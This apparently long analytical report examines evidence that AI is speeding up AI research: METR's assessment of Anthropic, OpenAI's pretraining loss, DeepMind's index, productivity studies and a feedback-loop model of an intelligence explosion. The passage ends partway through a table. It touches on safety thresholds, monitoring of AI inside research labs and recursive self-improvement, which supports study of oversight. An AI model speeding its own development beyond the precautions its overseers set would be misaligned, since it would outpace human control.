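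The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is the faster progress that came with reasoning models in 2024, which reached Anthropic late. If a company got the full benefit of those models a year after OpenAI, its pace would double a year after everyone else's, even if AI had done none of the research.

This would explain why the ratio shrinks when other developers are included. It would also explain why METR's starting period looks slow, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate may be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year, and it spent 2024 and most of 2025 below that, the current pace of 29 points would be less than one and a half times normal.

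Some public evidence counts against nostalgebraist's explanation. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models were already gaining about 15 points a year on the AECI. That is close to the 14 points a year that reasoning models have gained on Epoch AI's index, and well above the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If the two indexes have similar units, Anthropic's models already had most of the 2024 speed-up before October 2025. However, the 15-point figure is an average over 19 months, so progress could have been slower at the start of that period.

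A company that is only catching up should also slow down once it reaches the leaders. Anthropic has instead moved ahead, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 5 points above the previous public record. Since December 2025, the record score across all companies has risen by about 21 points a year, 1.5 times the usual 14, which is close to METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers. So catching up may well explain the difference between 1.4 and 1.9, but it can't easily explain the speedup that other companies share.

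Rodriguez mentions that the economist Karthik Tadepalli also checked METR's result using public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it.

Ord objects to the same scores for a different reason, arguing that Claude Mythos Preview's much larger training run probably caused a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress since October 2025 has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Of the yearly total of 29 points, about 8 would come from the jump and 21 from everything else. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, fits this view. It belongs to a smaller class of model, and its score was back on the trend from before Mythos Preview.

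But larger training runs are a normal part of AI progress, and they also contributed to the pace before October 2025. Subtracting the effect of size from the later period only would understate the acceleration. METR's finding that training compute had not grown unusually fast also suggests that Mythos Preview was a large increase in size within a steady long-term trend. How much of Ord's correction is justified depends on how evenly such increases were spread across the two periods, which is hard to check because Anthropic's compute figures are not public.

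Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the main evidence Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR has confirmed that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good defence of METR's judgement, but it gives outsiders nothing new to examine. Someone who trusts METR should probably believe a figure near 2, but the published scores alone better support something like 1.4 or 1.5, with AI as a likely but undemonstrated cause.

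Even a firm figure would apply only to well-specified tasks. METR is more uncertain about what the acceleration means for broader, vaguer work, which includes much of AI research.

### Why the true figure may be higher

In a summary reprinted by the German site uncutnews.ch, METR gives three reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months. Anthropic is still automating more of its research, which could speed up progress again. Growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects.

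The first reason bears most directly on an intelligence explosion because it concerns whether the pace is still increasing. Anthropic's successive publications offer a small hint that it is. In September, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its document on Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 document was 1.7, and METR's figure with the newest models was 1.9. Estimates would rise if each new model were further above the old trend line. They would also rise after a single change of pace, because the first few models after the change provide little information about the new slope and later ones bring the estimate closer to the true value. The first figure was also only a lower limit, so the sequence is weaker evidence than it looks.

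Mathematics illustrates the third reason. Rodriguez says METR observed that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks hasn't sped up much, even while AI was helping to solve problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. A benchmark with a fixed set of questions can't measure a model's ability to do something harder than those questions.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration. It found no sign that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the following 12 months, and it could not rule out much faster progress within six months. But its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its final view. Anthropic removed the details from this part of the assessment as well.

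McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that the pace could by default increase further. In the statement ETV Bharat reprinted, he was more cautious than METR about the size of the effect, which he considered hard to quantify, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

The assessment surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong. Several forecasters have since moved their predicted dates earlier.

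### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic chose a ratio of 2 as a warning line in its safety policy. At that ratio, AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic planned to have certain precautions in place by then, including close monitoring of AI inside its own research and security strong enough to keep the best-resourced hackers from stealing its models.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work had reached the threshold of moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements in its models.

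*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

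On the same day as its assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in existence on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning line. It also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, as KSL noted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line already.

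Part of the disagreement comes from two different ways of measuring a doubling. METR's figure of about 2 compares Anthropic's present progress with its past progress, while Anthropic's August statement compared its present research with the same research without AI. If METR is right that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, a doubling of the historical pace means that AI makes current progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic has therefore roughly reached a doubling by METR's measure but may be slightly short of one by its own. The 1.7 figure is a little too low, however, because METR's 80% does not count the help AI was already giving before October 2025.

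No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even 1.7 from 2. If a company waits for clear proof that it has crossed such a threshold, the proof will probably come well after the crossing, and faster research leaves less time to add the precautions. METR had raised a related problem in May, when it criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

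Anthropic has since changed its position. Rodriguez reports that in the latest filing for its share sale, the company says it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It says it will evaluate the implications but describes no other response.

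## OpenAI's pretraining loss and Google DeepMind's capability index

OpenAI's records show that its pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026, while Google DeepMind reported that October that its internal capability index was still rising at its usual rate. But the two companies measure different things, and OpenAI attributes only a small part of its speedup to AI.

### How log-perplexity works

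Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a text, a base model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. Log-perplexity, the usual form of pretraining loss, is the average penalty per token over a long text.

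Suppose a model has read the first word of the line of code "average = total / count" and predicts the rest.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| = | 90% | 0.11 |
| total | 50% | 0.69 |
| / | 80% | 0.22 |
| count | 10% | 2.30 |

The average penalty is 0.83. A better model might use an earlier line, where the programmer stored the number of items under the name "count", and give that token a probability of 20%. Its average penalty would drop to 0.66. Raising the probability of the equals sign from 90% to 99% would lower the average by only 0.02. Once a model has learned the easy tokens, most further gains must come from the hard ones, which often depend on what the text is about.

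Perplexity is easier to picture than log-perplexity. In an example from HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*, a model that can narrow the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. The two models above have perplexities of about 2.3 and 1.9.

Even after models have saturated a benchmark, they still predict many tokens in ordinary text poorly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out that most modern benchmarks would reveal little about GPT-2 or GPT-3, and that the benchmarks of their day were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. Researchers could track loss across all three models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), also describes loss as an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast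 how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Loss can't fall to zero, because no model could always guess which of several sensible names a programmer will choose. Nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor is 0.50 for a given text, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.65, the same fall removes 55%. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor.

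### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI published its pretraining loss record on 22 November 2026. The company tests each base model on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. Most of the figures below come from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which also gives scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | AECI |
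|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | not given |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two connected lines to OpenAI's 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Thirteen models are few for fitting two lines, and 机器之心 gives METR's range for the ratio as roughly 4 to 10.

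The break is striking because standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to training compute, would suggest a slowdown. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematical results once the company upgraded to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old slope and 4.6 months at the new one. The unreleased model is already nearly halfway to 0.70, and the rest would take two and a half months at the new slope.

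These dates are little help in predicting what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The training that follows pretraining was also improving while the loss fell, so OpenAI's models may just have happened to be at 0.76 when they became able to do the mathematics.

### A backlog of human research

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. METR, by contrast, judged that AI probably accounts for most of the extra speed at Anthropic. OpenAI's modest claim is fairly believable, because an AI company trying to attract investors has little reason to play down the role of its own product.

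In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a more specific explanation: OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied ideas already worked out, and then used computing power it had not been able to exploit before. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date is close to METR's break. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for a very large training run, which outsiders usually put at three to four months. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

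OpenAI's figures fit this account well. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a year or less, when AI could not have been doing much of the research. It then hardly moved between GPT-4 and o3, apart from a dip with GPT-4.5. METR's slower line therefore averages a fast period with a long stall, and the stall makes 2026 look more exceptional. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year. If that is OpenAI's normal pace and 2026 was a catch-up year, the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

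Anthropic's losses are a useful comparison because the company did not have OpenAI's particular backlog. The two companies test their models on different data, so only the rates at which their losses fell can be compared. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.279 in February 2025, and Anthropic's best unreleased model had 0.225 in November 2026. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year between the first two models and about 0.031 a year between the last two, so the rate rose by roughly three-quarters. This is consistent with some general acceleration in pretraining, but far less than a sevenfold one.

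If gw's explanation is right, OpenAI's line should flatten in 2027 as the backlog runs out. If AI is increasingly responsible, the line should stay steep or get steeper. The unreleased model doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a large backlog could easily last one more training run.

### Compute, data and ideas

Compute alone probably doesn't explain the progress in pretraining. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms now drive most of the growth in capability. Anthropic still needs a lot of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, so its total spending on compute may matter more than the size of any one training run.

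Better data may have contributed more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on fairly easy tests. Newer data multiplied compute efficiency by 12, and newer recipes multiplied it by 3.7. These models used at most 10¹⁹ calculations, ten million times fewer than McCandlish's figure, so the proportions could be quite different for frontier models.

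The split matters for Pachocki's forecast that AI could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession, as early as 2027. He bases the forecast on progress in mathematics, where OpenAI's models went quickly from little success to producing many results. He admits that neural network research relies more on experiments, but says researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. An AI that was good at finding such ideas could improve model designs very quickly. If most of the gains come instead from collecting, filtering and testing data, AI could still help, but much of the work would have to wait for training runs.

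### Is the break an artefact of the test?

Toby Ord suspects that part of the break comes from measuring loss on code. Companies now train their models more heavily on code, so a newer model may predict code much better without improving as much at anything else.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested this concern on 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It measured the loss of their base models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't fully answer it, because the sample didn't include OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than other companies.

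OpenAI's models might also do well because they have learned the habits of OpenAI's programmers from similar code. But Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on the same test, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol and well below GPT-4.5's 0.876. So a company other than OpenAI can reach a low loss on this code, although one outside model is no evidence of when the break happened.

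Changes in technique can also distort the comparison, such as new ways of dividing text into tokens or training objectives other than predicting the next token (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover also describe how a company could make a strong model look weak by preventing it from ever writing the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite on any test containing a Z. Such tricks would matter if governments or companies agreed to limit loss, as Pachocki proposes. They probably don't explain OpenAI's record, because they raise loss and OpenAI's loss fell.

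Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help interpret the results. Losses on ordinary prose would test Ord's suspicion directly. Training compute for each model would help separate the effects of bigger runs from those of better methods. The dates when pretraining finished would be more informative than release dates, which also depend on later training and commercial plans.

### Why general ability has not sped up as much

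Pretraining loss does not measure any of what a model gains from reinforcement learning and written reasoning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3 has 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. OpenAI's models therefore improved rapidly during the company's flat period in pretraining.

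Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of how much AI progress is not reflected in loss. Among models built on equally good base models, the ECI score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. So about half of the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but its ECI scores did not speed up nearly as much. METR researchers offered a possible reason in a short note on 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. A newer model could be far better at predicting the next token but gain less from long reasoning, so its benchmark scores would improve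 less than its loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

Loss falling seven times faster therefore does not mean that AI is progressing seven times faster. The faster fall does give OpenAI better base models to train further, and the benefits may not have appeared yet.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and DeepMind credited this to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

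That 88% is compatible with a wide range of programming speeds. Suppose every code change used to take a programmer the same time. If AI now makes 12% of the changes alone and doesn't help with the others, the programmers finish the same work 1.14 times as fast. If it also halves the time they spend on the other 88%, they finish 2.3 times as fast. The steady index is more informative because it measures the models the whole process produces.

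In an interview on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here means AI helping to build its successors, with people still involved.

Both statements can be true. Suppose an index rises 14 points in one year, all from people and compute. The next year, people and compute add only 9 points because further gains have become harder to find, and AI adds the other 5. AI is now a major factor, but the index rises no faster than before. More frequent releases wouldn't necessarily change the pace either, since four models that each add 2 points raise the index as much as one model that adds 8. DeepMind's pace may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview.

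The October report and Kavukcuoglu's interview remark are harder to reconcile if the recent gains he described include Gemini 4 Argon, whose above-trend score DeepMind had explained without mentioning AI. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it relied on measurements, while the remark included no figures. DeepMind could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing its pretraining losses and the index scores of Gemini models released after Argon.

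## What AI adds to real work inside AI companies

If AI is speeding up the development of new models, it must do so through the daily work of the people who build them. AI companies have published striking figures about that work, such as an eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. But writing more code, finishing tasks sooner and making faster research progress are different things, and a large gain in one may bring only a small gain in the next.

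### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on code and the other half on choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. AI then makes the coding 8 times as fast but doesn't help with anything else. If each project still needs the same mix of work, a project that took 40 hours now takes 22.5, and the whole job becomes about 1.8 times as fast:

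1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

If coding takes up half of a job, doing it instantly would make the whole job only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when its engineers began producing much more code and human review became a bottleneck.

The researcher in this example writes only 1.8 times as much code as before, because the number of projects has grown by that much. Coding now takes less than five hours a week. To produce 8 times as much code, the researcher would have to keep coding for 20 hours a week and put far more code into each project.

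That may be worthwhile if code can partly replace other work. For instance, a researcher could test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. The Cobb-Douglas model, which is common in economics, allows for this replacement. If each kind of work originally took half the time, output in the model is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work.

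| Use of the week | Coding hours | Code | Other work | Overall output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of work in each project | 4.4 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Same timetable as before AI | 20 | 8 times | unchanged | 2.8 times |
| More hours on code | 30 | 12 times | half | 2.4 times |

Under this model, the researcher gains most by keeping to the old timetable. But if code can't replace other work at all, the old timetable brings no gain, because the researcher has 8 times as much code but has chosen no more experiments and interpreted no more results.

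### What the eightfold figure counts

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021–2025, but 2024 is the safer choice because output per engineer was flat until then and was already climbing in 2025. The count includes code written by Claude, which made up more than 80% of the total in May 2026.

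Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would hardly have given someone that job for four years, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. A post on Redwood Research's blog made a similar point about the share of code that AI writes. Its guess was that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

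Under a Cobb-Douglas model, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, 8 times as much code implies roughly 2.8 times as much research output per person. The estimate stays between 2.7 and 2.9 under a fairly wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will have moved hours away from coding, but AI must then have made coding much more than 8 times as fast to produce the same amount of code.

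The estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is still worth as much. In METR's early-2025 trial with experienced programmers, those who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use it. If Claude's code uses 1.8 times as many lines as human code to do the same work, output rose about 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1. If half of what remains is code that wasn't much needed, the uplift falls to 1.5.

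But the calculation assumes that AI gives no help with the other half of the job. Anthropic tested one part of that half using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

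The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' ideas won only about 20% of the time. So Claude's research judgement seems to be improving but is still unreliable. Claude does far better on well-specified tasks. When Anthropic asked models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

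AI progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because it also depends on compute for experiments and training. Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times as fast to double the overall pace. The figure is about 8 times in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as Redwood understands it. Anthropic's statements imply about 40 times, which Redwood finds very hard to believe. If each doubling of researchers' speed has the same proportional effect, researchers working 2.8 times as fast would make progress 1.6 times as fast by Redwood's guess, 1.4 times by the AI Futures Project's model and 1.2 times by the figure Anthropic's statements imply.

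An eightfold rise in code could therefore mean that AI progress is only 20% to 60% faster. METR's October estimates imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 70% faster, slightly above this range. AI may have become more helpful since spring, but code counts alone can't confirm it. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

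Better data on working time would narrow the range. If Anthropic's researchers now spend much less of the week on code than they did in 2024, code is probably a poor replacement for their other work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time and use several measures together, since each has weaknesses that others can offset.

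### How much of the work Claude leads

Another approach is to list the tasks in AI research and rate how much of each one AI does. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), named after a standard American database of jobs, divides the work into more than sixty tasks. They fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments and models, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI rated each task on this scale:

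| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task |
| 3 | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the task with little or no human involvement |

Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, summarises the ratings as showing that AI led at writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs, but gave only occasional help with choosing what to work on, dividing up compute and deciding which models to release. No task reached level 5. Epoch AI based its list on published research and brainstorming and calls the ratings quite subjective, so they are more useful for showing where AI helps than how much.

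OpenAI used the same six groups to sort the text its coding agents produced for researchers. Between January and August 2026, the amount of text rose in every group, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. This broadly agrees with Epoch AI's ratings. However, a decision takes far fewer words than a program, so counting text understates any role AI plays in planning.

In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own records. It divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each of them every month. The share of work that Claude led, at level 4, rose quickly:

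| March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

By August, Claude was at level 3 or 4 in more than 90% of the work. A year earlier, most of the work had been at level 2. Anthropic found no part of the work that Claude did autonomously.

Claude produced the ratings using Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic then compared them with staff ratings. Globaia reports that Claude and a staff member chose exactly the same level 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed 35% of the time. A rater who stays close to the average opinion will usually agree with each person more often than those people agree with one another, so Claude's higher agreement rate doesn't mean that it understands the work better than the staff do.

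Claude's rating was within one level of the staff member's 97% of the time, but this is an easy standard to meet. Since more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, a rater who always answered 3 would also be within one level almost every time. The 26% figure depends on telling level 3 from level 4, which this check can't test, so the exact share is quite uncertain. The rise from 1% is more believable, because errors in the method would have to change a great deal in five months to produce it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

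The index doesn't measure speed, and neither does Google DeepMind's figure for code changes that still need a person. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that a share of work also doesn't show how AI changes what a company does. Suppose people do 100 hours of work, and Claude adds 35 hours' worth of tidying that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude then leads 26% of the total, but the original work takes as long as before.

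OpenAI's figures on agent use have the same limitation. By mid-August, for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, and the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, running time doesn't show how much research the agents completed. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but available compute had grown too, so AI was not the only possible cause.

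### METR's trials with programmers

METR measured the effect of AI on speed more directly in a randomised trial, which ran from February to June 2025 with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

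METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

A bigger problem was who took part and what they submitted. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably kept others away. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks where METR had forbidden AI.

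This kind of selection can hide most of a real gain. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand, and AI cuts four of them to one hour but doesn't help with the rest. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If the programmer keeps three of the four tasks where AI helps out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining seven tasks is only 11%.

METR therefore thinks its second set of estimates probably understates the true gain. It also had trouble measuring time, because some programmers did other work while an agent was running. The trials support only the conclusion that in 2026 AI probably makes experienced programmers faster, by an unknown amount. The slowdown of early 2025 involved older tools and people working on code they knew very well, so it is poor evidence about an AI company today.

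The first trial is still good evidence that self-reports can be unreliable, because the programmers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work. This is a strong reason to distrust the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026, especially since no one compared their answers with measured times.

### Do real tasks lag behind the benchmarks?

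The writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a real research job. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections based on capability scores are roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

The OpenAI data behind this comparison come from researchers' sessions with coding agents. An AI classifier estimated how long a person would need for each task and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. The 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own figure because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

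Naam's figure for OpenAI looks about right. In October, OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks was 46%. If success falls as gradually with task length as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's tests, that rate implies a time horizon of about two hours at 50% success and 12 minutes at 80%. Even the two-hour horizon is far shorter than GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon in METR's tests, so the gap doesn't depend on choosing the stricter 80% success rate.

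Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with a copy of Claude judging the results. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% because Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were, not by how long they would take a person, and an open-ended problem may take only an hour.

Part of the gap may arise because the two measures are based on different people's working times. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer needs, but someone who knows the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for such an expert, a one-hour task at OpenAI might count as ten hours in METR's tests. Naam accepts this but says the gap is much larger than tenfold. A full tenfold correction would reduce OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to about threefold.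 At the recent pace of progress on METR's tests, the benchmarks would then be six or seven months ahead of real work, instead of about a year and a half.

The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If one real request in ten failed because of unclear instructions or a broken tool, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would fall from 27 minutes to about 8, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 3 hours 20 minutes. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but a small error in it could greatly change the 16-minute figure.

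Another detail in the data supports Naam. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, researchers had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Without that help, the agents would have succeeded less often.

AI can still save researchers a lot of time when its horizons are short. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the average time falls from 180 minutes to about 112, so the work goes 1.6 times as fast. The saving would be smaller if mistakes were hard to spot. Naam's evidence therefore counts more against claims that AI can replace researchers than against claims that it speeds them up.

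Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. For an intelligence explosion, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size, since a growing gap would mean that benchmarks overstate the pace of progress as well as its level. But researchers also gave agents more complex work during 2026. If they first handed over only the simplest one-hour tasks and later harder ones, the success rate on one-hour tasks could stay flat even as the models improved. OpenAI could test this by giving its October models the tasks researchers set in June.

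## Whether faster progress feeds on itself: the AI Futures Project's forecast

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded, largely from METR's assessment of Anthropic, that this would probably happen in 2027. The forecast may be right, but it depends on a feedback loop whose strength nobody has measured well.

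### When a loop speeds up

One number, r, measures the strength of the feedback loop in a hypothetical AI company with a fixed stock of chips, where AI does all the research. Each time the company's cumulative research effort doubles, its software efficiency (the capability it gets from a given amount of computing) doubles r times.

Better software also supplies more researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the model assumes that research labour is proportional to efficiency. Two things then change after every doubling:

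1. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last.
2. Twice as many AI researchers do the work.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The dividing line is r = 1. For r = 1.5 the factor is about 0.79, so progress accelerates. For r = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. Small differences in r have a large effect over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient. The table starts from an assumed first doubling time of four months.

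| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
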